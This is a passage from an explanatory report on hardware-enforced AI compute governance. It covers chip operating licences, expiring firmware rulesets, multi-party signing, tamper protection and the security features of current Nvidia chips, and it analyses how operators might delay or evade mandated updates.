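An operator who blocks outside files to avoid the update also blocks the licences the chip needs. Nobody has to find the chip or send it a signal, so the method also works on chips that have disappeared. A smuggled chip would stop working once its licences ran out, and its new owner could get more only by deceiving the issuer.

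### From offline licensing to minimum versions

Researchers first proposed these licences mainly to make stolen and smuggled chips useless. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers described them in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* in January 2024. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a similar proposal the same month. This approach is usually called offline licensing because the chip can check a licence without contacting a server.

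O'Gara and colleagues divide the RAND version into three parts: the licence, a meter that measures how much the chip has been used, and the action the chip takes when it has no valid licence. The meter could measure, for example, elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. The chip could stop completely or slow down a single function. A milder form, Intel On Demand, is already on the market and lets customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip.

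CNAS also recognised that the hardware could force updates. Its example design has a security module that blocks the chip if the firmware is out of date or if a required operating licence has lapsed. When a flaw was discovered, users would have "no choice but to update". But an operator can stop the chip from receiving notice that newer firmware exists.

Petrie estimated that the 2024 design for adding licences to existing chips would take three months to reach a proof of concept and six months to reach a more robust version. The change would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. Petrie's licences did not set a minimum version. They would let regulators refuse approval to smugglers, or to everyone if a dangerous capability appeared.

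In their 2025 flexHEG design, Petrie and Aarne added a minimum firmware version to the licence. Their guarantee processor blocks the AI chip if it has operated for too long without a new licence, or if the installed firmware is older than the licence's minimum version. An operator who withholds new licences to avoid an update will therefore eventually have the chip blocked anyway.

An issuer could get a similar result by asking each chip for an attestation report and granting licences only to chips on version 6. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar scheme for existing chips, in which new licences would depend on evidence that the operator has followed the rules. That evidence has to leave the data centre, whereas a chip can check locally whether it meets a minimum version.

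Neither method works on a chip that doesn't yet require licences, because the first firmware with a licence check is an ordinary update, which an operator can refuse. Manufacturers can install it on new chips before sale, but owners of older chips would need some other reason to accept it.

### What the chip checks

In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip looks for a licence when it starts up and whenever the previous one expires. It checks four items in the licence file, and the minimum version from the flexHEG design would be a fifth.

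| Item in the licence | What the chip checks | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | It matches the chip's own permanent ID | Using one licence on thousands of chips |
| Licence number | It is higher than the number of any licence the chip has already used | Using the same licence repeatedly |
| Allowance | It is a reasonable amount, for example not a negative one | Faulty values |
| Signature | It matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware | Forged licences |
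| Minimum version | It is no higher than the version the chip is running | Working under outdated rules |

If the licence passes, the chip records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks in its memory for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does not compute until it gets one.

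The check on licence numbers also stops an operator from returning to an older version. Suppose an operator holds licences 7 and 8, which allow version 5, and licence 9, which requires version 6. The operator can use up 7 and 8 first. But once the chip has accepted licence 9, it will permanently reject 7 and 8, so the operator cannot use them to return to version 5.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. All AI chips can count them, and they are a close substitute for hours of use. The example licence in the 2024 paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 7.7 days on a chip with an assumed speed of 1.5 billion cycles a second, or 5.8 days at 2 billion. A 90-day licence at the slower speed would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ cycles.

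### How long an operator can hold out

A licence issued before the update keeps its old minimum version, and the issuer has no way to take it back. The longest possible delay is therefore the total time on all the licences an operator holds when the minimum version rises:

delay = time left on the loaded licence + time on all unused licences

The number of spare licences an operator holds matters as much as the length of each one. An operator with a single 90-day licence, loaded just before the change, can refuse the update for 90 days, while one with three can refuse it for 270 days, or about nine months.

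A large operator with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed needs about 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the new cap. It could finish three such runs in 90 days and nine in 270. With 7-day licences and no spares, it could still complete a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than double the new cap. Licences would have to last less than three days to stop this operator from starting and finishing any run above the new cap after the change.

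An operator who expects stricter rules has a reason to stockpile licences. In 2024, Petrie proposed that regulators issue more licences only after receiving a signed report from the chip showing that it had used its earlier ones. If regulators allowed each chip one spare 90-day licence, an operator could delay an update by at most 180 days.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a design in which operators cannot collect licences in advance. The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling some essential function. To get a licence, a block generates a random number and sends it out, and the issuer signs a licence valid only for that number, so nobody can prepare one beforehand. An operator could still build up a block's allowance by requesting and loading several licences in a row, so the issuer would have to limit how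 often it grants them.

**Dates and cycles.** Petrie and Aarne's design could measure a licence's length with either a clock or a cycle counter, and the choice affects how long an operator can delay an update by saving up licences. If each licence ends on a fixed date, extra licences with the same end date add no time. The operator can then delay only until the latest end date on any licence it holds, which the issuer knows because it chose the date. Fixed dates require the chip to have a clock that the operator cannot stop or set back.

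A 90-day licence gives less protection if its clock starts only when the operator loads it, because the operator can hold it unused without losing any of the 90 days.

An idle chip doesn't use up a licence that allows a set number of cycles. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave chips unused to save up time. Suppose an operator receives 90 days' worth of cycles every 90 days but runs its chips only half the time. After four periods, it has saved enough for 180 days of full-speed work. The saved cycles don't expire, so the operator could keep them for years and then carry out a large run under rules that everyone else had replaced.

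Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a possible remedy. An issuer could also write a licence that ends after 90 days or 1.2 × 10¹⁶ cycles, whichever comes first.

### What shorter licences cost

Shorter licences reduce the delay but increase the number of renewals. The table gives the figures for an operator with 100,000 chips. The last column assumes that renewal dates fall evenly across the period and that the operator has no spares.

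| Licence period | Licences a year | Average per day | Longest delay without spares | Chips that stop if the issuer is offline for two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | About 406,000 | About 1,100 | 90 days | About 2% |
| 7 days | About 5.2 million | About 14,300 | 7 days | About 29% |
| 1 day | 36.5 million | 100,000 | 1 day | All |

Petrie expects operators to automate most of the licensing work, and large companies own most AI chips. But O'Gara and colleagues list checking licences across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open research problem. Even if only one renewal in 10,000 failed, an operator with 100,000 chips would have about 41 chips stop each year with 90-day licences and about 520 with 7-day licences.

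The issuer has to sign many more licences if every chip contains many separate locks. In one calculation for the 2025 design, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand security blocks each, and two licences per block per day. The issuer would then have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second.

Operators also depend on the issuer's systems. Petrie recommends that licences last long enough, perhaps several days, for people to restore a broken connection or find another route, such as a satellite link. The signing keys need protection from loss and theft. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently once their licences ran out, so Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in different places. A thief who copied a key could issue unlimited licences. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage.

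Spare licences would get an operator through an outage, but they would also let an operator that refuses an update keep running its chips for longer. Power cuts make this conflict worse because, in the 2024 design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its loaded licence. Saving the balance would require secure rewritable memory. An operator that restarted every chip once a week would need 52 licences per chip a year, even if each licence had a 90-day allowance. If it only claimed to restart the chips and kept the power on, it would use about four a year and save 48, enough for more than eleven years. Issuers would therefore need reliable reports of which licences each chip had used.

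An issuer could vary the licence period, for example by issuing 90-day licences when no update is due soon and shorter ones in the months before a planned update. This would not help in an emergency, because the issuer would have no warning and operators would already hold long licences.

### Isolated sites and long training runs

Staff can carry licences into an isolated data centre by hand, as they can updates, and with licences they have a reason to do so, because the chips will stop without them. Petrie suggests that the operator request licences by sending its chips' ID numbers to the regulator, by email if necessary.

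Delivering new licences to an isolated site by hand every week or every day would be a burden. Petrie and Aarne propose data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. A diode could bring licences in without any risk of secrets leaving by the same route.

Some safeguards against stockpiling do not work with a one-way link because they require data to leave the site. This data may be a report that a chip has used its old licences or, in Petrie's 2025 design, random numbers that come to about 10 kilobytes. Petrie acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may worry about leaks. A guard checking the outgoing data would struggle to tell a truly random number from an encrypted secret. Licences with fixed end dates suit these sites better, because no data has to leave the site and the issuer can prevent stockpiling by not issuing licences far in advance.

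A single expired licence could also hold up thousands of chips in a long training run, because the chips depend on one another's results. During the 54 days of Llama 3 training that Meta documented, 7-day licences for the 16,000 chips would have required about 123,000 renewals. Petrie proposes storing several licences on each chip so that when one expires the chip can go straight to the next, but this again means giving operators spare licences.

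Installing the update usually requires a restart. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they can restart the chips under version 6 and continue from the last copy. But if the run is already larger than the new cap allows, version 6 will block the rest of it. A developer who has spent months on such a run has a strong reason to refuse the update until the run is finished. Regulators could avoid this conflict by issuing a last licence for version 5 to cover runs already under way. However, the operator could then also use the chips for other work under the old rules.

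### The power to switch chips off

The main objection to operating licences is that whoever issues them can also switch chips off for reasons unrelated to updates. A government could refuse licences to a company that criticised it, or to a whole country during a trade dispute. O'Gara and colleagues warn that too much central control over chips could hinder legitimate business and infringe personal freedoms.

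Some supporters see the same power as an advantage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "controllable pause button" with which governments or international bodies could halt large-scale AI development. Licences could also carry other conditions. In an interview for *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), Fist suggested that protocols could allow a developer to release a model only after it had scored well enough on a test, such as one for safety.

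In December 2024, CNAS wrote that it was not advocating an ability to shut chips down remotely at will, and that offline licensing does not imply one. The issuer cannot cancel a licence already on a chip, but if it stops renewing, the chip will stop when its licences run out. An operator with 90-day licences might have up to three months to negotiate or go to court, while one with daily licences would have hardly any time. Shorter licences therefore give operators less time to put off a legitimate update, but also less protection from an unfair shutdown.

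Foreign buyers may be especially reluctant to accept expiring licences. China has already accused Nvidia of putting backdoors into its chips (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). A licence check would leave buyers dependent on whoever held the signing keys, even though it would be publicly documented rather than a secret backdoor.

Part of the danger comes from issuing a separate licence for each chip, which lets the issuer cut off a smuggled chip but also makes it easy to single out one operator. Separate licences also require a list of chips, which Dalrymple's original flexHEG vision didn't need. An issuer who only wanted to force updates could publish one licence for all chips, with a minimum version and an end date. It then couldn't cut off one operator without cutting off everyone. With 7-day licences, it would publish 52 files a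 year instead of millions. Smuggled chips could use the public licence too, but only if they ran up-to-date rules.

The usual reply to the objection is to divide the authority to issue licences among several parties. Petrie suggested in 2024 that each licence be signed by several regulators, or by some fraction of an approved group, such as two thirds, so that a thief with only one stolen key could not produce valid licences. CNAS suggested that the parties could include both governments and companies.

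Requiring more signatures does not always protect operators, however. If a licence needs *k* signatures from a group of *n* issuers, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. For a group of six, the numbers are as follows:

| Signatures required | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Issuers needed to keep licensing the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |

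If one signature is enough, no chip stops unless all six issuers refuse. But a state that opposed version 6 could then keep signing version 5 licences for its own operators. Requiring all six signatures prevents this, but lets any one issuer shut down every chip. Under Petrie's two-thirds rule, three issuers could stop the chips and four could keep the old version in use.

The group could let any one issuer renew a licence but require a large majority to raise the minimum version. The chip would then have to get the new minimum from a second file, signed by the majority. An operator with one friendly issuer could keep renewing its licences and never load that file, unless the chip also stopped when the majority's previous file expired.

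## What happens if the rules themselves expire?

If a ruleset has an expiry date, the device stops or restricts the AI chip on that date unless the operator has installed a newer ruleset. An operator can therefore delay an update only until the current rules expire. But the parties who sign the rules must also keep producing new ones. If they fail to agree in time, even cooperative operators may lose the use of their chips.

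### How an update lifetime works

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes giving every firmware update a limited lifetime. The approvers who must sign each new ruleset write the lifetime into the update, and a clock on the device tracks it. If the lifetime runs out before the operator installs the next update, the device locks down.

The paper suggests a lifetime of about one month for the first versions, so that the approvers can fix bugs quickly. They could choose longer periods, such as three months, once the firmware is stable, and shorten them again if AI develops so fast that the rules need frequent changes. Petrie and colleagues had already proposed in August 2024 that devices block any chip whose operator goes three months without installing an update.

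Suppose version 5 of the rules, which caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, expires on 1 April. On 1 February the approvers sign version 6, which lowers the cap to 10²⁵ and expires on 1 May. An operator who dislikes the lower cap can keep version 5 until 1 April, when the device locks down and only version 6 will start it again. Refusing version 6 cannot delay the lockdown, because version 5 already contains the expiry date.

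As with licences, a fixed end date works best. If the rules' lifetime began at installation, an operator might restart it by reinstalling version 5.

The approvers cannot shorten the lifetime of rules already in force, so an operator can delay an update for at most the lifetime they chose last time. In the earlier example, the operator with 100,000 H100s could complete one run at the old cap if that lifetime were one month, and three runs if it were three months.

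Short lifetimes mean more work for approvers and operators. With a one-month lifetime, approvers have to test and sign at least twelve updates a year, even if the rules stay the same, and operators have to install them all. If every update also raised a version counter with 32 usable steps, the counter would run out in two years and eight months.

Compulsory updates also make a faulty release more dangerous. Cautious operators normally wait to see whether a new version crashes other people's machines, but an expiry date limits how long they can wait. In the worst case, version 6 could contain a fault in the code that accepts updates. The device would then reject version 7 and lock down permanently when version 6 expired. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues listed faulty updates and stolen or deleted signing keys among the problems that still needed research.

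### How this differs from an operating licence

An operating licence is a file that the operator renews separately from the firmware. With an update lifetime, the operator renews the chip's permission to run by installing the new rules. This leaves nothing to stockpile, because the only file that will keep the chip running after 1 April is the next ruleset, which contains the lower cap.

Every device running the same ruleset has the same expiry date, so nobody has to keep a list of chips, and the approvers cannot cut off one company or one smuggler without cutting off everyone. The same is true of a single public licence for all chips.

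One drawback of a shared expiry date is that every device still running the ruleset stops on the same day, whereas licence renewals can fall on different days. Operators can avoid this by installing the next ruleset early and in batches, provided the approvers have signed it.

### Lockdown, throttling or a baseline

A full lockdown puts the most pressure on operators, since they can do no work until they update. It also gives the approvers a great deal of power, because they could add a rule that forced chips to report what their owners were doing, and an operator would have to accept it or leave the chips idle. By 2025 Petrie and colleagues had concluded that the best way to avoid this was probably to use the devices only for verification, without compulsory updates.

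A milder option is to throttle the chip, making it run more slowly. Ansari describes a version of this in RAND's licensing scheme, where an expired licence would reduce a chip to 1% of its normal performance. An expired ruleset could have the same effect. A hundred thousand H100s would then do the work of a thousand. If the throttled chips still applied version 5 and otherwise ran at 40% of peak, they could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days and one of 10²⁶ in about eight years. Throttling alone therefore delays a forbidden run without preventing it, and an operator can shorten the delay by using more chips.

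The device could also fall back to a restrictive baseline ruleset that no later update can remove. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares this ruleset to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee operators some forms of computation whatever the approvers decided.

| After expiry | What the operator can still do | Pressure to update | Main weakness |
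|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Nothing | Strong for every operator | Harmless work stops too |
| Throttling | Whatever the old rules allow, but slowly | Strong for operators who need speed | Operators with many chips can still finish large runs |
| Baseline ruleset | Small-scale or permanently approved work | Weak for operators who need nothing more | Nobody can force operators to accept repairs to it |

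### Setting the baseline

A baseline could allow any computation on a small enough cluster of chips. In the 2024 proposal by Petrie and colleagues, each chip would by default exchange data with other chips only very slowly. To form a cluster, the operator would name its members, and the chips would then confirm that they had the same list and that their combined computing speed was below a set limit. Data could move quickly within the cluster but only slowly in or out. The limit on data moving in or out might apply to an average over several days, so that the operator could load data quickly at the start of a job and remove the results at the end.

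The proposal gives two ways to choose the maximum size of a cluster:

- Regulators could start from the training run they consider dangerous, and set the limit so low that even many clusters together could not feasibly complete it. They should leave a wide margin, because better algorithms will reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability.
- They could start from the unrestricted chips already in the world. If anyone can build a cluster of a certain speed from those, a lower limit on the new chips achieves little.

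These methods can give very different answers. A cluster of 100 H100s at 40% of peak would take about eight years to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, which may seem safe. But someone with 1,000 unrestricted H100s could complete the same run in about 290 days, and if many people could obtain that number, the second method would allow clusters ten times as large. Petrie and Aarne describe the underlying difficulty, which is that a baseline that allows too much leaves little for the updatable rules to control, while one that allows too little is hardly better than having no baseline.

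The limit on communication may also become less effective over time. It works because large training runs need fast connections between chips, but developers are learning to manage with slower ones. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. An operator with 100,000 chips could divide them into a thousand permitted clusters and try to train one model across all of them. Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing legitimate scientific computing. Regulators setting a permanent baseline would have to choose a limit that would still work years later.

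A baseline also reduces the penalty for refusing new rules. A company that only runs approved models for its customers could ignore version 6, let version 5 expire and continue as before. This does little harm if version 6 only restricts large training runs, which the baseline would block anyway. Petrie and colleagues suggest that most chips serving finished models could work under the baseline by design, so that only developers would need more than the baseline allows.

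The problem comes when the approvers want to restrict something the baseline permits. Suppose they discover that a permanently approved model can help people make weapons. They could ban it in version 6, but an operator could let its ruleset expire and keep running the model under the baseline.

A bug in the baseline would cause the same difficulty. Suppose a fault in the membership check let one chip belong to two clusters at once, so that an operator could join many small clusters into a large one. The approvers could publish a repair, but the original baseline would still be valid, because its permanence protects operators from later restrictions. An operator could then let its current ruleset expire, fall back to the faulty baseline and decline the repair, which would give it more freedom than updating.

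Petrie and Aarne say a major downside of any fallback version is that closing a security hole in it would require the users' cooperation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a fallback as too difficult for early flexHEG devices, though later ones might include it. The first devices with expiring rules would therefore probably have to rely on lockdown or throttling.

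### When the approvers cannot agree

In the same paper's basic arrangement, every approver has to sign a new ruleset. Suppose the approvers are three states, A, B and C. A wants to lower the cap to 10²⁵ operations, B wants to keep it at 10²⁶, and neither will sign the other's draft. On 1 April version 5 expires and every device locks down, although none of the three wanted to stop AI work altogether.

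Such a deadlock could also happen by accident. If all three signatures are required and C loses every copy of its signing key, no later ruleset can take effect.

An approver could also demand concessions as the deadline approaches by threatening not to sign an update. Carrying out the threat would normally hurt the approver too, because its own chips would stop along with everyone else's. The danger is greater if one state has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign any update and keep working while its rivals' chips shut down.

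The paper's remedy is a lifetime extension, a signed approval that lets the current ruleset run longer. It would need fewer signatures than a new ruleset, perhaps a majority or even one. In the example, B and C could extend version 5 to 1 July while negotiations continued. A disagreement would then leave the old rules in force instead of stopping the chips.

Extensions also reduce the pressure to agree. If one signature is enough to extend version 5, B can keep extending it and reject every stricter draft. At least the other states would know that B was blocking the change, and could respond.

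A baseline that allowed most ordinary work might make extensions unnecessary, because letting the rules expire would do less damage. But the paper predicts that major states would still refuse to be shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

### Extending the old rules in secret

An extension can bring back the problem that expiry dates were meant to solve. Suppose all three states sign version 6 on 1 February, but an extension needs only one signature. State A installs version 6 in its known data centres but keeps 10,000 H100s on version 5 at a hidden site. Before 1 April, it secretly signs an extension of version 5 and loads it onto those chips.

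The chips accept the extension because its signature is valid, and they cannot detect that version 6 exists. At 40% of peak speed, they could pass the new cap of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. They could reach the old cap in about 290 days if A kept signing extensions. Meanwhile, the other states' chips would block any run above 10²⁵.

Without extensions, an operator that refused version 6 would run out of time on version 5. The secret extension gives A more time without the new rules. A version counter does not prevent this, because A never installed version 6 on these chips. Unless an extension named particular devices, any other operator who obtained a copy could also use it to stay on version 5.

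*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes three defences, which the approvers could use separately or together.

If an extension needed two of the three signatures, A could not act alone, but any two states could block it and use the threat of a lockdown to make demands of the third. If it needed all three, no state could be deceived, but any one of them could cause a deadlock again.

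A larger group makes both kinds of abuse harder. With nine approvers and a threshold of five, it would take five to extend the old rules secretly and five to block an extension. However, nine states would probably take longer than three to agree on new rules. According to the paper, some people might welcome the power to block extensions because they could use it to press for greater safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

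The states could require attestation, in which every chip reports the version it is running. A report of version 5 after 1 April would reveal the secret extension. But A could claim that the 10,000 chips had been lost in transit and could not report.

Outsiders would struggle to disprove this today. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. They add that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A's hidden site would be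 right at that limit.

An international agreement could improve on these figures because inspectors could demand records, whereas Epoch AI worked from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre is feasible, because so few companies make them. Devices with expiring rulesets would mostly be new, so tracking could cover them from the start. But thieves could still take some chips during transport, and small thefts would be easier than large ones.

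Another way to deal with missing chips is to require a separate operating licence for each chip and refuse one to any chip that has disappeared. This would bring back the list of chips and the power over individual operators, both of which update lifetimes avoid. If A could issue licences for its own chips, it would also have to prove that it had not issued any for the missing ones.

**Signing devices that block conflicting approvals.** Each state could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor like those attached to the AI chips. The processor would put a serial number or date on every approval, record what it had signed, and reject any request that conflicted with an earlier one. Once A had signed version 6, its processor would not approve an extension of version 5. If A signed a long extension first, the processor would later reject version 6, and B and C would notice that A's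 signature was missing.

This works only if every copy of the key is inside such a device and all the devices share one record. But a state needs backups, as Petrie recommends for licence-signing keys. If A had two signing devices with separate records, it could sign version 6 with one and extend version 5 with the other.

Petrie and Aarne point out that proving a state had not signed something would probably require evidence from every device containing its key. B and C would have to be sure they knew about all of A's devices. A would also physically possess those devices and might need to break into only one, whereas removing the restrictions directly would mean tampering with thousands of AI chips. The paper leaves the details of these signing devices to further research. If extensions also needed two signatures, A would have to find a partner that could also get around its own signing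 device.

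## What must a chip contain for an expiry date to hold?

A chip can enforce an expiry date if it can tell when its permission has run out, stop working then, and prevent its operator from changing either function. Current AI chips can reject unauthorised firmware and prove their identity. But their designers were mainly protecting owners and customers from outsiders, whereas an expiry date must work even if the owner tries to bypass it. Proposals for adding this protection range from a firmware update to thousands of extra circuits inside each chip.

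### The necessary parts

| Part | Role in enforcing an expiry date | Weakness it guards against | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Runs only signed firmware, which contains the expiry check | Altered firmware without the check | Signature checks that start from permanent code, with important steps repeated |
| Version counter | Blocks firmware from before the expiry check existed | A return to old firmware | A stored number that can only rise |
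| Clock or usage meter | Shows when permission has run out | A false or reset reading | Several independent readings that the chip compares |
| Protected permanent memory | Keeps records while the power is off | Changes to those records | Memory that only one trusted component can write to |
| Device identity | Ties licences and reports to one chip | One licence serving many chips | An ID that the owner can read but not change, and a signing key that never leaves the chip |
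| Halting mechanism | Stops or slows the chip after expiry | Work that avoids the check | Checks tied to operations the chip cannot do without |
| Tamper protection | Keeps the other parts as the maker built them | Physical changes to the device | Seals for inspectors, or sensors that disable the chip |

A design that uses a single public licence can omit device identities, and one that measures the licence in clock cycles can omit the clock. For the 2024 firmware design, Petrie rated firmware checks, rollback protection and protected memory as highly important, but tamper protection as only moderately important. Physical attacks might require expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

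Protected memory may be scarce. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, like those that hold the version counter, but guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence burned one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences and about 25 years with 90-day ones. A chip without such memory could request fresh permission every time it starts, but an isolated data centre would have to send out a message after every power cut.

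### Clocks and meters

A usage meter only has to count while the chip is working, but a clock also has to keep time while the chip is switched off, so it needs its own power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a battery inside the protective enclosure, which would have to last through shipping and storage. The clock would correct itself for changes in temperature and pressure, and the device could delete its keys if sensor readings were suspicious. How to protect such a clock from interference remains a research question.

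A chip that loses track of time has to treat its permission as expired, or an operator could avoid expiry by stopping the clock. A flat battery could therefore lock an honest operator's chip.

Users can reset the operation counters in today's AI chips. A licence meter would have to allow resets only under fixed conditions, such as when the chip accepts a new licence. It would also need to keep its total when the power fails. Saving the total to permanent memory after every operation would be slow and wear out the memory, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving it about once an hour and adding a capacitor that stores enough energy for one last save.

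Comparing several meters makes tampering harder, but only if the operator is penalised for a mismatch. Petrie suggests that the chip discard the rest of its current licence after a mismatch.

### Stopping the chip

For an expiry date to work, the chip must stop when no new permission arrives. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which a trusted outside monitor sends an encrypted trigger that disables or slows a GPU. This could help a data centre's owner stop a misbehaving AI system, but an operator who wanted to keep the chip running could try to block the trigger. Petrie instead proposes a "deadman's switch", which stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

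Slowing the chip is a milder option. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, and tested ways to restrict its memory system. Their best methods cut performance by up to 80%. The added circuits would be tiny, and the chip would settle at its new speed in far less than a millisecond.

Shrinking the cache, a store of frequently used data, cut the speed at which a language model processed a prompt by up to 80% but hardly affected the speed at which it wrote the answer. Delaying access to the cache slowed the writing instead, with little effect on prompt processing. A chip with expired rules would therefore need several restrictions at once.

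An 80% cut in performance is also much weaker than the cut to 1% of normal performance in RAND's licensing scheme. Ma and Forzani tested how fast chips ran finished models, not how fast they trained new ones. If training speed also fell by 80%, an operator with 100,000 H100s would need about 145 days instead of 29 for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Ma and Forzani also assumed that nobody could alter the chip's hardware.

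### Tamper evidence and tamper response

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one deletes keys or disables the chip when someone tries to open it.

Evidence of tampering may be enough when the chip only has to report. If an operator opens a chip's enclosure in March and an inspector finds the damage in June, the inspector can disregard every report the chip has signed since the previous visit and ask what the chip was doing. An operator who fears discovery therefore has good reason not to open the enclosure. Data centres usually have cameras already, and Petrie and Aarne think seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring would be fairly simple to adapt. Old seals were not perfect, but an operator would struggle to open a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

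The same delay would defeat a promise about future use. If an operator removed the restrictions on 10,000 H100s in March, it could finish about three training runs of 10²⁵ operations by June and continue afterwards unless someone took the chips away. Deleting the keys would not prevent this, because a chip needs its signing key to produce reports but not to run computations. The device has to disable the chip before the operator can remove the restrictions.

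Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- Capacitors could send a damaging surge of voltage through the chip. This needs only simple additional circuits, so it could work on existing chips.
- Designers could spread thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip. An antifuse is a tiny connection that a high voltage closes permanently. If the chip needs most of them open, closing them makes it useless. This method requires changes to the chip itself.
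- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy part of the chip. This is the most experimental of the three.

Mechanisms that disable a chip when they detect tampering need sensors that work even when the device is unplugged, and therefore a battery. One alternative needs no battery. It derives a secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so any damage changes the key. This suits reporting better than enforcement, because losing the key does not damage the computing circuits.

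False alarms would do much more damage with tamper response than with seals. If each chip had one false alarm every thousand years on average, an operator with 100,000 chips would still lose about 100 chips a year. Repairs would also be difficult, because the enclosure should stay closed for security. A larger enclosure around a whole rack of servers would be quicker to design, but it would contain more parts that could fail. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so the rack could keep working after a few failures.

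The barrier that keeps tools out must also let heat escape, and Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. An air-cooled design could use metal-coated foam, which lets air through but blocks any straight path inside. A liquid-cooled design could keep its own coolant sealed in and pass only the heat through the barrier.

No enclosure is certain to prevent tampering. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably break the best current ones, though the cost per additional device is hard to estimate. Ansari argues that governments should therefore aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of perfect protection. To deter companies and criminal groups, an enclosure only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. A state that attacked its own chips would leave traces. Altering chips one at a time is also impractical at scale, so Ansari considers a hidden flaw introduced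 at the factory a more serious threat from states.

This argument is persuasive for chips that inspectors can visit, but it helps little with smuggled or hidden chips, which are a main reason for wanting expiry dates. Inspectors can't check the seal on a chip they can't find, so the only protection left is the chip's own response to tampering.

### What current chips have

Public evidence is limited because chip designs are mostly secret. In 2024, Petrie found that Nvidia's product brief for the H100 listed secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation, which cancels trust in a signing key. Rollback protection needs somewhere safe to store the oldest permitted firmware version, so Petrie inferred that the H100 also had protected permanent memory. The brief did not show how much of that memory was free for recording licences. According to the Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute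 on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), each chip also has its own identity key, and nothing can change the firmware between loading and the next reset.

Two boards with the same model of chip can have different security features. During a shortage of a separate security chip called the CEC, Nvidia offered versions of the A100 and several related products without it, according to Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*. These boards still had secure boot and rollback protection but lacked firmware attestation and key revocation. A regulator relying on attestation would therefore have needed to know which version an operator had bought.

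Since the H100, Nvidia has mainly improved its chips' identity and attestation. In Blackwell, the next generation, it fuses a private signing key into the circuits during manufacture and never exposes it to software. Confidential computing, which hides customers' data from the cloud company, now works across up to eight Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia announced its next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, in 2026, and VentureBeat reported that it extends encryption across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. In a June talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), Nvidia still called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

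These features would help an issuer recognise a chip and check its firmware. The evidence on the other necessary parts is weaker:

- **Rollback.** Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists a return from version 1.8.0 or later of one H100-generation firmware package to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported". That could mean the hardware blocks it, or only that Nvidia offers no help with it.
- **Metering.** Ansari calls the existing counters the weakest basis for enforcement against a hostile operator.
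- **Physical protection.** Ansari cites RAND's finding that the H100's security features do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.
- **Halting.** In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia states that its GPUs have no kill switches and should not have them, because building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

In April 2026, Ansari described hardware off-switches as a plausible technology with no working prototypes. That September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described CNAS's idea for a chip that needs valid authorisation as a proposal.

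### The embedded off-switch

A licence check in firmware gives an attacker a single target. Petrie's 2025 design would instead place thousands of security blocks throughout the chip, each of which stops some essential function when its permission runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

Each block has four main parts:

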